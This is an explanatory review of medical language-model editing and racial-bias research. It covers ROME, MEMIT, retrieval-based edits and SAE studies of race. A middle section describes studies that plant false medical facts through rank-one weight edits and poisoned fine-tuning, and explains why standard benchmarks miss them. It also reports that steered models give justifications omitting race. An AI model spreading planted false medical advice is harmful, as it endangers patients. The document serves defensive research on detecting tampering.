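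A medical version would need different labels. A web search can check whether a drug treats pneumonia, but not whether a patient is allergic to it, so claims about patients need to be checked against the chart. Labels for treatment advice should record which guideline supports it and as of what date, because correct advice goes out of date. Labels should also record how much harm a mistake could do, because RLFR treats all false claims alike, whether the error is an invented date of birth or a tenfold overdose.

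Some of the labels would have to cover omissions, because RLFR's probes are applied only to what the model wrote and can't detect a missing warning about a dangerous drug interaction. Clinicians would also need to label correct claims that the model should keep, so that the reward doesn't train it to withdraw good advice whenever the probe wrongly flags it.

Clinicians couldn't label claims on RLFR's scale. At one minute per claim, checking 5 million claims would take about 83,000 hours, or roughly 40 years of full-time work. A language model could more realistically label most of the claims, with clinicians checking a random sample. The final test should use a separate set of clinician-labelled answers that comes from a different hospital and isn't used to train the probes or the model.

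## Correcting and corrupting medical facts by editing weights

Medical facts change more often than developers retrain their models. In 2016, for example, the makers of the antidepressant vortioxetine changed its US brand name from Brintellix to Trintellix because people kept confusing it with Brilinta, a drug that prevents blood clots. A model trained mostly on older text may still give the old name. Weight editing can correct a single fact like this, but it can also replace a true fact with a false one.

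### How ROME changes one fact

Meng and colleagues introduced ROME, short for Rank-One Model Editing, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). ROME treats the second weight matrix of a feed-forward block as a store of facts. Any matrix can act as a store, as *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) explains, because it turns each input vector (a key) into a particular output vector (a value). In a feed-forward block, the key k is the list of neuron activations, and the second matrix W turns it into the value that the block adds to the residual stream:

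v = Wk

Suppose a developer wants the model to complete "The US brand name of vortioxetine is" with "Trintellix". ROME takes three steps:

1. Run the prompt and record the key k at the last token of "vortioxetine" in one chosen layer.
2. Use gradient descent to find a new value v*, which makes the model answer "Trintellix" when the block outputs it.
3. Change W so that k produces v*.

The third step uses this formula:

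W′ = W + (v* − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

The first bracket is the difference between the new value and the old one. C summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, and multiplying by its inverse shifts the change away from directions common among other keys. The division scales the change so that W′k equals v* exactly. The update is one column of numbers multiplied by one row, so it has rank one, like a LoRA adapter with r = 1.

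In an invented example with two-number vectors, the key for vortioxetine is (2, 1) and W leaves every vector unchanged, so the old value is also (2, 1). The value that produces "Trintellix" is (2, 3). Ordinary text uses the first number more than the second, so C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. C⁻¹k is (0.5, 1), and the divisor is 2. ROME adds (0.5, 1) to the second row of W and leaves the first row unchanged. The second output number becomes 1 + 0.5 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 3, as intended.

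The edit also affects similar drugs. If the key for sertraline, another antidepressant, is (2, 0), its value changes from (2, 0) to (2, 1). Without C, the second number would have risen by 1.6 instead of 1, so C reduces the interference but doesn't remove it.

Meng and colleagues also point out that edits work in only one direction. A model edited to give "Trintellix" as the brand name of vortioxetine may still fail to name vortioxetine when asked which drug Trintellix is, and correcting that takes a second edit. They describe ROME as a tool for studying how models store facts, not as a practical way to update those facts.

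### Editing many facts

MEMIT, which Meng and other colleagues presented in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), changes many facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) describes it as a relaxed version of ROME. In simplified form, MEMIT looks for the new matrix W′ that minimises:

λ‖(W′ − W)K₀‖² + ‖W′K₁ − V₁‖²

K₀ contains keys whose values should stay the same, K₁ contains the keys of the facts to edit, V₁ contains their new values, and λ balances preserving the old values against storing the new ones. ROME requires the new value to fit exactly, while MEMIT accepts a close fit, so it can solve for a batch of facts in one calculation. Its developers report that it handles about 100 times as many edits as other methods.

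*AlphaEdit* (2024) adds stricter protection to MEMIT by removing any part of the change that would alter the values for the keys in K₀. In the example, protecting sertraline's key (2, 0) means the change can't depend on a key's first number. AlphaEdit would add (0, 2) to the second row of W, which still gives vortioxetine the value (2, 3) but leaves sertraline's value at (2, 0). A real model stores so many facts that few directions are completely unused, so some interference remains.

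Interference builds up when a developer makes edits one after another. In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli edited GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, one fact at a time. With both ROME and MEMIT, the edits increasingly changed the model's answers about neighbouring facts. The model lost almost three times as many earlier edits with ROME as with MEMIT.

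### Repeating an edit and reasoning with it

A model can learn to repeat a corrected answer without being able to use it for a patient. Chen, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, tested the two abilities separately. They took questions from two sets of medical exam questions, MedExQA and MedMCQA, and kept the ones that the model answered wrongly. After each edit, they asked the model three kinds of question:

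- the edited question itself, with the answer options in a new order
- a new clinical scenario that requires the same fact, written by the language model DeepSeek-V3
- an off-topic question that the model had answered correctly before the edit

If the edited question asks which stain identifies a particular corneal disease, the scenario might describe a patient's cornea and ask how the laboratory should confirm the diagnosis.

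The researchers compared six methods. LoRA fine-tunes the model on the new answer, and ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit work as described above. AnyEdit splits a long answer into chunks and edits them in order. GRACE stores the edits in a separate codebook and leaves the original weights unchanged. These are the accuracies on MedMCQA after a single edit, in per cent:

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: edited question | New scenario | Off-topic question | Llama 3.2 3B: edited question | New scenario | Off-topic question |
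|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 46.6 | 41.6 | 70.8 | 14.4 | 33.7 | 52.9 |
| ROME | 32.7 | 29.6 | 61.6 | 25.7 | 25.1 | 56.1 |
| MEMIT | 28.3 | 25.2 | 64.8 | 25.0 | 23.0 | 48.5 |
| GRACE | 36.0 | 29.2 | 80.7 | 26.7 | 7.0 | 93.0 |
| AnyEdit | 36.6 | 25.5 | 78.9 | 23.0 | 23.0 | 78.1 |
| AlphaEdit | 43.9 | 31.2 | 86.7 | 32.6 | 27.8 | 77.5 |

Every method scored below 50 per cent on the edited questions with both Llama models, although these methods often score above 90 per cent on general facts. MedExQA gave similar results for the edited questions, but its scores for the 8B model seem to be based on only 46 questions.

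Some of the scores may not reflect the edits at all. Guessing among four options would score about 25 per cent, and most of the scenario scores are close to that. The starting score of 0 comes from discarding every question the model had answered correctly, so almost any disturbance could raise it. In the 3B model, LoRA did much better on new scenarios than on the questions it had trained on, which would be odd if the model had learned the facts. GRACE doesn't change the 8B model's weights, yet it did about as well as ROME on the scenarios.

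The same problem affects the off-topic questions, where the score starts at 100 per cent and can only fall. Two controls would separate real learning and damage from noise: retesting the unedited model with the answer options reordered, and editing in an unrelated fact.

Chen and colleagues also replaced the bare answer with an explanation the model had written from a textbook reference. This improved performance by an average of 7.7 per cent in the 8B model and 11.3 per cent in the 3B model. The explanation in their published example also discusses why the question's other options are wrong, which could help the model answer the edited question without improving its understanding of other cases.

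The damage from repeated edits is much clearer. After 50 MEMIT edits, both Llama models scored 0 on tests of factual recall and mathematics, and their output included random punctuation. AlphaEdit did much less damage. After 100 edits, the 8B model's factual recall score had fallen from 51.9 to 48.4, and its mathematics score from 77.9 to 76.5. But its accuracy on medical questions in MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell by 9.5 per cent, compared with 3.3 per cent on the other subjects.

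The contrast was greater in Qwen2.5 7B. After 100 AlphaEdit edits, its scores on factual recall and mathematics had risen slightly, but its accuracy on the medical questions in MMLU had fallen by 28.3 per cent. A hospital that checked only the model's general abilities would have missed the decline.

### Where to make the edit

ROME's developers supported their choice of layer with causal tracing, the form of activation patching used in the earlier Space Needle example. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) summarises the results as pointing to feed-forward blocks in the early and middle layers. Editing a fact where tracing had located it seemed natural, and many researchers treated a successful edit as proof that the location was right.

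Hase and colleagues found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) that causal tracing didn't predict which layer would be best for replacing a fact. They could often change a fact by editing a layer other than the one that tracing had identified. In one variant of the task, tracing results did correlate with editing success, but the choice of layer predicted success much better. They conclude that a successful edit doesn't show that the chosen layer was necessary or the best choice.

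The residual stream helps to explain this. Suppose layer 6 adds a vector that makes "Brintellix" more likely. An edit to layer 9 could cancel that vector and add a stronger one for "Trintellix", even if layer 9 had nothing to do with the original fact. Tracing finds where the model currently carries the information, but an edit can work anywhere that a new signal will override it.

Chen and colleagues edited four groups of layers in each model and got the best results from layers 4 to 8. They infer that models store medical knowledge mainly in the shallower layers, which is the kind of conclusion Hase and colleagues warn against. The experiment gives a good reason to edit those layers, but it doesn't show where the knowledge is. This difference between locating a fact and changing it also affects the knowledge maps discussed earlier.

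Locating components can still help with other tasks. It helped CircuitLoRA with arithmetic, though that method measured what changed during fine-tuning instead of tracing a fact in the original model. For a medical edit, a developer would do better to try editing several layers and compare the results on a separate set of validation questions than to rely on tracing to choose a layer.

### Storing edits outside the weights

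A developer can avoid changing the weights by keeping new facts in an external memory. *MedREK* (Xia, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that stores each fact as a key and a value. The key represents the subject and the relation, such as "vortioxetine" and "US brand name". The value is a short sequence of learned vectors, which the system places before the question when it retrieves the fact.

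MedREK encodes a question as a vector q and compares it with the closest key k. It retrieves the stored value only if:

q · k > q · p

Here p is a learned vector that serves as a threshold. If no key is similar enough, the model answers as usual.

The main difficulty is telling similar facts apart. An earlier system, RECIPE, received a question about which drug interacts with clofedanol and retrieved a fact about camostat instead. MedREK reduces such errors by encoding questions and keys with the same small network. The researchers tested it with 100 simultaneous edits on their new benchmark, MedVersa, which covers 20 medical subjects. These are the results in per cent:

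| Method | Meditron 7B: edited question | Rephrased question | Unrelated question | HuatuoGPT-o1 8B: edited question | Rephrased question | Unrelated question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 70.3 | 49.2 | 89.7 | 55.7 | 45.2 | 79.5 |
| RECIPE | 57.9 | 57.4 | 84.2 | 51.5 | 51.4 | 79.6 |
| MedREK | 74.5 | 70.5 | 99.5 | 69.5 | 63.3 | 99.1 |

MedREK's largest advantage is that it leaves unrelated answers unchanged. The test for this is fairly easy. For example, an edit about treating a rare enzyme deficiency is paired with a question about when infants begin purposeful movements. The rephrased questions are also simple (one replaces "treatment" with "therapeutic management"), so the scores don't show whether a model can apply an edited fact to a patient.

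On a second benchmark with 100 edits, MedREK retrieved the correct entry for 99.7 per cent of the edited questions, but the model answered only 78 per cent correctly, so most of the errors must come from how the model uses the retrieved vectors. Clinicians can't read those vectors, and the researchers didn't compare them with the obvious alternative of putting the fact into the prompt as ordinary text.

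MEMIT did much better here than in Chen and colleagues' experiment, where it ruined the Llama models after 50 edits. The two experiments used different models and questions, but Xia and colleagues also made all the edits together, while Chen and colleagues made them one after another. If that explains the difference, a developer with new corrections should return to the original weights and apply the whole list again instead of adding to a model that has already been edited.

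### Edits about medical images

*MedMKEB* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for editing models that read medical images. It has 6,987 questions about images, each with a new answer to edit into the model. The researchers tested fine-tuning and four editing methods on three general and three medical models, but did not include ROME, MEMIT or AlphaEdit.

Most methods could make the general models repeat the new answer, but getting them to apply it was harder. The researchers tested this with questions that combined the edited answer with other facts from a medical knowledge graph. MEND, which uses a small network to adjust the weight changes, made HuatuoGPT-Vision repeat the new answer 99.97 per cent of the time, but the model correctly answered only 23.2 per cent of the questions that combined facts.

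IKE, which puts the new fact and some examples in the prompt, had the best score on the combined questions in two of the three medical models, at 39.0 and 42.4 per cent. With IKE, LLaVA-Med repeated the new answer only 7.9 per cent of the time. Xu and colleagues suggest that LLaVA-Med's medical fine-tuning may have weakened its ability to learn from a prompt. A hospital that plans to supply new facts through the prompt should therefore check that medical fine-tuning hasn't damaged this ability.

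Most methods also changed many answers about unrelated images, but MEND preserved 57 to 93 per cent of them, depending on the model. All these edits replace a correct answer with a similar wrong one, as in MedVersa, because researchers can easily produce many false facts. A real correction would agree with the image and the model's other knowledge, so it might be easier to learn.

### Planting false facts

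In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024) used an update like ROME's to insert false medical statements into models. They tested 1,025 statements on GPT-J, Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Meditron 7B. After an edit, the probability of the correct completion fell and that of the false one rose sharply, even when they rephrased the prompt.

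Each edit changed about 1.1 per cent of the model's weights, roughly the size of one feed-forward matrix in GPT-J. Because the update has rank one, about 20,000 numbers can fully describe it. The researchers seem to have tested the statements one at a time, so the results don't show that a single model could hold all 1,025 and still work normally.

The false statements also affected answers to related questions. After an edit that linked the blood-pressure drug nitroprusside to high blood sugar, GPT-J repeated the error when asked about other aspects of the drug. Across the test set, the models' free-text answers became more similar to the planted statement. Han and colleagues conclude that a model can reason with the false fact, but this measure can't show that, because an answer that only repeats the error in different words would also score as similar.

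In another test, they wrote false statements linked to 1,048 questions from the US medical licensing exam. In 36 per cent of cases, the altered Llama 3 gave a different answer from the original model. Some of the original answers may already have been wrong, so this figure isn't the share of correct answers that the attack changed.

These results look stronger than Chen and colleagues' results for corrections, but correcting a fact is also harder than corrupting one. An attacker succeeds if the model repeats a false dose when someone asks about the drug. A developer who corrects a dose also needs the model to apply it correctly to a patient with kidney failure, combine it with other facts and keep its answers about similar drugs unchanged. Shallow learning may therefore be enough to cause harm but not to correct an error safely.

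### Why ordinary tests miss planted errors

Han and colleagues report that the edited models kept their performance on other biomedical tasks. In the main article, this claim rests mostly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts ordinary text, and on whether answers to unrelated prompts stay the same. Neither is an exam score, and perplexity would hardly change if a model had one wrong fact among many thousands.

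An exam probably wouldn't reveal the error either. On a 1,000-question exam, changing one answer moves the score by 0.1 percentage points, while the sampling error is usually over 1 point. Even a question about the affected drug may not test the altered fact. Fine-tuning on thousands of bad answers can cause emergent misalignment, which a developer might notice, but planting one false dose probably wouldn't cause it.

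Careful tests of nearby facts might find more. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, after a single ROME edit, Llama 3.1 8B gave wrong answers to 38 per cent of the off-topic questions it had previously answered correctly. Part of that loss may be noise, but it suggests comparing a model's individual answers before and after a change reveals more than comparing total scores. The hospital can only make this comparison if it has answers from a version of the model it trusts.

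An edit can also make a model's writing worse. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* (Das, Tariq and colleagues, 2024) compared ROME with fine-tuning on poisoned data as ways to corrupt BioGPT, a small biomedical model, on questions about breast cancer care. In one example, the corrupted model recommended mesna for pain instead of Tylenol. Mesna protects the bladder during some kinds of chemotherapy and isn't a painkiller.

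The fine-tuned models wrote about as fluently as the clean ones. Text produced after editing with ROME was less fluent, less coherent and further from the correct answers. Poor fluency could help with detection, but it may only expose clumsy edits to older models, because BioGPT uses the architecture of GPT-2, and Han and colleagues saw no change in perplexity in larger models.

### Detecting tampered weights

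In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) studied poisoned fine-tuning in newer and larger models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. They trained models on clean or harmful answers about 1,000 patient notes from MIMIC-III and tested them on 200 others. GPT-4o recommended a COVID-19 vaccine in 99.5 per cent of cases after clean training but 20.4 per cent after poisoned training. Llama recommended a dangerous drug combination in 5.5 per cent of cases after clean training but 94.5 per cent after poisoned training.

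The researchers say that poisoning had little effect on standard medical tests, but their figures are less clear. In GPT-4o, the drug attack lowered the score on PubMedQA, a set of questions about research abstracts, from 67.7 to 61.2 per cent, a drop of about three times the standard error of the difference. The score rose in the attack that made the model recommend unnecessary tests. One of the clean models scored 61.6, so someone who saw only the poisoned model's 61.2 would have no reason to suspect it.

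Yang and colleagues found that the largest values in Llama's LoRA matrices, especially matrix B, grew with the share of poisoned training examples. Using this to detect poisoning requires a clean adapter for comparison, since nobody knows how large the values in a single adapter should be. And if the values grow because the training data contradict what the model learned earlier, training on a correct new guideline could increase them too.

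Shrinking the largest weights helped only a little. It reduced the success of the attack that promoted unnecessary X-rays from 100 to 72 per cent, but it worked less well on most other tasks. Rephrasing the input reduced the success of fine-tuning attacks by an average of 43 percentage points for GPT-4o and 17 for Llama. When the researchers simulated an attacker who had prepared for this check, rephrasing reduced success by only 10 points for GPT-4o and not at all for Llama.

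Asking another model to review the answers also failed to filter out the harmful ones. Yang and colleagues report that GPT-4 distinguished clean answers from harmful ones with less than 1 per cent accuracy. Guessing would give about 50 per cent on an equal mix, so the score may cover only the harmful answers, with GPT-4 labelling almost everything as clean.

Han and colleagues propose checking the model's file instead of its behaviour. The original developer publishes a hash, a short code calculated from the weights, and a hospital recalculates it from its own copy. Even the smallest change to the weights gives a different code. This is the most reliable defence against someone altering a model between its developer and the hospital, and the hospital does not need to know which fact to look for.

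A hash can't show whether a change is harmful, though. Legitimate fine-tuning also changes the hash, and a matching hash doesn't rule out corruption in the original developer's version. Han and colleagues therefore suggest keeping a permanent record of every update, with automated medical tests and approval by clinicians before anyone uses the new version. They acknowledge that nobody has tested these measures extensively at scale.

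A developer with a trusted copy of the original model could also subtract its weights from the suspect model's. A single ROME edit would appear as a rank-one change to one matrix, whereas ordinary LoRA fine-tuning changes many layers. Further fine-tuning could obscure that pattern, so the comparison would work best after each update rather than at the end.

### When a guideline changes

A guideline is usually harder to update in a model than a brand name because it contains conditions. In 2022, the US Preventive Services Task Force began advising people aged 60 or over not to start taking daily aspirin to prevent a first heart attack or stroke. Many people who have already had a heart attack should still take it, and the decision for people aged 40 to 59 depends on their individual risk.

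ROME is poorly suited to this change. It would attach the new advice to the key for "aspirin", and because the models discussed here read from left to right, the activation at that word reflects only the text up to that point. If the patient's age or history comes later in the note, the activation won't include it, and the model might advise a heart-attack survivor against aspirin. Editing makes more sense for a fact without conditions, such as vortioxetine's brand name, but even then the developer should test the model on similar drugs afterwards.

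Retrieval can supply the whole recommendation, including its exceptions and date. Clinicians can read the text, check its source and delete it when the next version appears. But the system may find the wrong passage, and the model may ignore the right one, as MedREK's results suggest. Anyone who can change what enters the prompt can change the advice. When Yang and colleagues added a hidden malicious instruction, GPT-4's rate of recommending vaccines fell from 100 to 4 per cent. A hospital can still inspect a prompt or a document much more easily than a weight matrix.

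Retraining is better for changes that affect many kinds of answer. In Chen and colleagues' test, LoRA scored best on new MedMCQA scenarios in both Llama models, but its performance collapsed when they trained it on one fact after another. A developer should therefore train on all the changes together and mix in examples of advice that hasn't changed. The training data should include patients who meet each condition and patients who don't, such as a 70-year-old who has had a heart attack and a healthy 70-year-old.

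For most guideline changes, retrieval seems the best first choice, mainly because mistakes are easier to see and reverse. The evidence is indirect, because Chen and colleagues excluded retrieval from their comparison and Xia and colleagues didn't include retraining. A fair test would give the same model the aspirin guideline in each of the three ways, then ask about patients who should stop, start or continue taking aspirin. It should repeat the questions after a later revision to the guideline, to check whether any old advice comes back.

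## Race in clinical predictions

When a model treats two patients differently because of their race, the difference may come from many associations in its training text. For example, Black patients in the United States receive less treatment for pain than white patients, and a model could learn this pattern from what doctors have written. No single fact causes the difference, so a developer can't correct it by editing one fact, as they could with a drug's brand name.

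*Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?* (Ahsan and Wallace, 2025) tested whether SAE latents can show that a model is relying on race, and whether switching those latents off stops this reliance. The study used the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with Google's general-purpose SAEs for a middle layer of each model.

### Finding a latent for race

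The researchers took one discharge summary each from adult patients in MIMIC-III who had reported their race as Black or white. They ran each summary through both models and recorded each latent's highest strength in the text. They then trained a probe to predict the patient's race from these values, with a penalty that removes most latents from the calculation. The most predictive latent in each model was one for African-American ethnicity, which they call the Black latent.

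This latent alone predicted race with an AUROC of 0.63 in the 2B model and 0.72 in the 9B model. These scores don't prove that the latent responds to clues other than explicit mentions of race, even though only 4.3 per cent of the summaries contain one. If one patient in eight were Black and only Black patients' summaries mentioned race, about a third of their summaries would mention it. A latent that responded only to those mentions would then have an AUROC of about 0.67. The passages that activate the latent are better evidence of what it responds to.

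### Relabelling latents on clinical text

Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues SAE latents, labels each latent based on general text, and some of these labels do not fit clinical notes. One latent labelled "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs" often activated on heart-valve replacements and tube changes. Another, labelled as relating to highway development, activated on words such as "bypass", which in the notes referred to blood flow. The first latent probably responds to replacing parts of any kind, and its label describes only the examples in the general text.

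Ahsan and Wallace therefore had Llama 3.1 70B write a new label for each latent, based on the ten clinical passages that activated it most strongly and ten that didn't activate it. They then tested the labels much as O'Neill and colleagues did for their medical SAEs.

Relabelling latents with a different set of examples can repeat the original mistake. One new label in the 9B model described patients who were Russian or spoke Russian, but the researchers inspected the latent by hand and found that it responded to any ethnicity. The error may reflect the hospital's patients, since Russian is the most common language among white patients in annotated sentences from MIMIC-III (Hu, Li and Gao, 2026, *Tracing the Latent Threads*).

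### What the latent responds to

The Black latent activated on "Black" and "African-American", and on conditions more common among Black patients, such as preterm labour and gestational hypertension (high blood pressure that develops in pregnancy). It also activated on cocaine use, incarceration, gunshot wounds and an altercation with the police. The researchers found similar associations in both Gemma models and in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b.

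An advantage of SAEs over a test for one particular bias is that they can reveal associations like these without anyone suspecting them in advance. However, Ahsan and Wallace published selected passages and didn't report how often the latent activates on such words. The latent could also activate on "cocaine" because an earlier sentence described the patient as Black. Running the same notes with the stated race changed to white, or removed, would show whether the word alone is enough to activate it.

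### Strengthening the latent

To find out whether the latent affects the model's answers, the researchers gave each model 500 summaries of hospital stays and asked whether the patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. The model had to state the patient's race, answer yes or no, and explain. They then repeated the test with the Black latent strengthened:

z′ = z + αz_max

Here z is the latent's normal strength, z_max is the strength of the most active latent, and α sets the size of the change. In the 2B model, α was 0.03, so if the most active latent had a strength of 200, steering would add 6.

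The share of patients judged to be at risk rose by 51 percentage points in the 2B model and 80 in the 9B model. Strengthening a latent for white patients lowered the share by 1 point in the 2B model and raised it by 9 in the 9B model. Both kinds of steering did change the patient's stated race. After the first kind, the 2B model described every patient as Black and the 9B model described 78 per cent as Black. After the second, the 2B model described 80 per cent as white and the 9B model described all of them as white.

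The contrast is good evidence that the effect doesn't come from just any disturbance to the model. The control is imperfect, because the latents for white patients came from later layers. In the middle layers, the researchers found only latents that also responded to phrases such as "white blood cell". They also didn't test random latents.

The size of the effect is harder to interpret. The researchers chose α on 100 other summaries to produce the most "yes" answers without making the text less fluent. The result therefore shows how much the latent can change the answer, not how much race normally affects it. The latent also responds to gunshot wounds and incarceration, so strengthening it might directly make a patient seem violent, as well as making the patient seem Black. A cleaner test would change only the race written in the summary and ask the same question.

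### Explanations that leave race out

Ahsan and Wallace searched the steered models' reasoning for words such as "African", "Black" and "racial", and found none in either model. In one example, the 2B model's output described the patient as African American, then gave stress, anxiety and medication for a mental health condition as the reasons for its "yes". A doctor reading this would have no reason to think race had changed the answer.

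The paper calls the explanations chain-of-thought, which usually means reasoning that a model writes before it answers. But the prompt asked for the answer first and the reasoning afterwards, so the experiment tests how the models justify an answer they have already given. It shows that a doctor can't conclude that race had no effect just because the explanation doesn't mention it. The experiment doesn't show whether a newer model that reasons at length before answering would mention race.

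### Inventing patients

The researchers next tried to reduce bias by setting the Black latent to zero. In the simpler of two experiments, they asked the models to invent short descriptions of patients with a given condition, and counted how many of the patients were Black. They compared ablation with an instruction to avoid demographics that only reflect stereotypes. These are the percentages of Black patients among 500 descriptions:

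| Condition | Model | No intervention | Instruction | Ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 2B | 88 | 64 | 46 |
| Gestational hypertension | 2B | 85 | 71 | 52 |
| Uterine fibroids | 9B | 99 | 84 | 73 |

Ablation lowered the percentage by an average of 34 points, about twice as much as the instruction did. The paper treats a lower percentage as better but gives no target, and the right figure depends on who actually has the condition. Ablation also replaced the activations with the SAE's reconstruction, and the researchers didn't test how much the reconstruction alone changed the descriptions. A developer who wants a realistic mix of invented patients could simply specify each patient's race in the prompt.

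### Reading real notes

In the more realistic experiment, the researchers gave the models summaries of real hospital stays and asked whether the patient was at risk of one of the same three conditions. They made two copies of each summary, one describing the patient as African-American and the other as white. They also used Q-Pain, a set of cases in which every patient should receive pain medication, and asked the models whether they would prescribe it.

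They measured bias using the model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no":

gap = (yes − no)_Black − (yes − no)_white

A positive gap means the model gives "yes" a higher probability for Black patients. If that probability would otherwise be 50 per cent, a gap of 0.15 raises it to about 54 per cent, and a gap of 0.51 raises it to about 62 per cent.

This time the researchers ablated every latent they could find that related to race or ethnicity, seven in the 2B model and nine in the 9B model. As a simpler alternative, they told the models not to make assumptions based on the patient's race.

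| Question | Model | Gap at the start | Gap after ablation | Effect of the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 2B | 0.15 | no change | bias reversed |
| Gestational hypertension | 2B | 0.18 | about 0.15 | reduced |
| Uterine fibroids | 9B | 0.51 | about 0.46 | reduced |
| Pain medication | 2B | 0.17 | no change | reduced |
| Pain medication | 9B | −0.20 | no change | reduced |

Ablation did almost nothing, even when the researchers applied it in five layers at once. The instruction worked better in four of the five tests, but on cocaine abuse it made the model lean towards "yes" for white patients instead.

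The starting gaps are also much smaller than the steering experiment might suggest. They are statistically significant, but the paper doesn't report how many answers changed from yes to no. In pain treatment, the 2B model favoured Black patients, while the 9B model favoured white patients.

Newer models show little sign of racial bias on the same cases. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, tested 17 models, 14 of them on Q-Pain. They varied the patient's race by stating it or by changing the name. None of their 1,386 comparisons remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests across the study. The few differences that remained significant after a weaker correction within a single model favoured Black patients.

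This is compatible with the Gemma result, because Young and Matthews counted sampled answers, whereas Ahsan and Wallace compared exact scores, which can reveal much smaller differences. A gap of 0.2 would change at most about five answers in a hundred, which the audit could easily miss. The choice of model mattered far more than race. The white male patient used for comparison received the high opioid dose in 6 to 93 per cent of answers, depending on the model and its settings.

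### When race is relevant to care

Ahsan and Wallace didn't try to remove all knowledge of race from the models. Doing so would push the models towards demographic parity, which requires a model to give positive answers at the same rate for every group. Suppose 30 of 100 Black patients and 10 of 100 white patients at a clinic have a condition. A perfect model would flag exactly those patients. If it had to flag 20 in each group, it would miss at least ten sick Black patients and wrongly flag at least ten healthy white ones.

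Erasing race could also remove medical information. The Black latent also activates on gestational hypertension and cocaine use, and a doctor treating chest pain needs to know if the patient has taken cocaine. If race and clinical concepts share latents, a developer can't switch off race without weakening the clinical concepts.

Some gaps in the table may not be biases. The largest was on the question about uterine fibroids, which are more common in Black women. The researchers argue that the model should judge each patient from the history in the note, without relying on how common a condition is in a group. Others might reply that a doctor estimating risk would reasonably consider both. A gap in pain treatment is more clearly a bias, because every patient in Q-Pain should receive medication.

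### Why one latent isn't enough

Adding a concept to a model is easier than removing it. Steering can make a model treat a patient as Black with one strong signal that later layers respond to, but ablation has to block every signal that carries race to make the model ignore it. As with CAST, ablation may also come too late, after attention has carried the information to other tokens. Ablating one latent may have had more effect when the model invented a patient because no race had been stated beforehand.

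Superposition can also spread a sensitive attribute over several nearly independent directions, so each captures only part of it, as Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran (2026) explain in *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*.

An experiment outside medicine suggests how many directions might be involved. In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) had two small models decide on university and job applications in which the names suggested the applicants' race. They searched for a subspace that represented race, which meant that copying its contents from one applicant to another should change the decision in the same way as changing the name.

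The subspaces that worked best had 500 of the 2,048 dimensions in Gemma 2B and 1,000 of the 3,072 in Llama 3.2 3B, which doesn't prove that race needs that many dimensions. Replacing the subspace's contents with their average across races reduced Gemma's bias by 57 per cent in admissions and 38 per cent in hiring. But the admissions subspace stopped working properly when the researchers put the applicant's details in a bulleted list or stated the applicant's race outright. A hospital that changed the layout of its notes might face the same problem.

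Prompting was no safer in these tests. Telling Gemma not to discriminate raised its bias score for hiring by 137 per cent, and some other instructions made it reject everyone. Prompting's better results on clinical notes may therefore depend on the model and the wording of the prompt.

### Gender and race in another model

Gender seems easier to locate inside a language model than race. *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2025) applied activation patching to OLMo-7B-Instruct, an open model. When asked to invent patients with multiple sclerosis, the model made 94 per cent of them women, compared with about 76 per cent of real patients in the United States.

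They ran the sentence "The patient is Male" through the model and copied the feed-forward activation for "Male" into the run that was about to describe a patient. To find where this worked best, they calculated a score for each layer and token:

score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

Here p is the probability that the model writes "Male". If p rises from 0.06 to 0.53, the score is 0.5, because p has risen by half of the possible increase.

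Copying the activation worked best at layer 18, on the last token of the condition's name. At normal strength it didn't change the patient's gender, but at double strength it made every patient male. An activation from "prostate" in a prompt about prostate cancer worked too. It also changed "she" to "he" in 25 of 26 sentences about nurses, secretaries and other workers, so the model seems to use the same signal outside medicine.

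For race, patching had an effect at layer 4 and around layers 18 to 20, but no single layer was as effective as for gender. Patching eleven neighbouring layers at once worked better, though not completely. This supports the idea that race is more spread out than gender, at least in this model.

Ahsan and colleagues also used patching to measure bias. They removed references to gender from 1,000 notes about women with anxiety, then patched in each gender and asked the model about the risk of depression. It said "yes" 3.5 percentage points more often for women than for men. A similar test found a difference of 8.25 points between Black and white patients, but the result varied widely between prompts. Stating the patient's race in the prompt instead gave a difference of 4.3 points. The doubled activations may have exaggerated the bias, so stating the race seems a better guide to what would happen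 in a hospital.

### Direct and indirect clues in three more models

Hu and colleagues used sentences from clinical notes in MIMIC-III that either state a patient's race or only suggest it, for example by mentioning a Spanish interpreter. They studied versions of Qwen2.5, Mistral and Llama 3.1 with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

The researchers trained separate probes on sentences that stated a patient's race and sentences that gave only indirect clues to it. They then looked for neurons in the last four layers whose output pointed in the same direction as each probe. For Black patients, the probes for stated race pointed towards words such as "African" and "black", while those for indirect clues pointed towards places such as Haiti and the Caribbean. One of the Qwen neurons linked to Black patients made the words "racist", "Harlem" and "segregation" more likely. The two sets of neurons only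 partly overlapped, so a developer who removed the neurons for stated race could leave much of the information from indirect clues in place.

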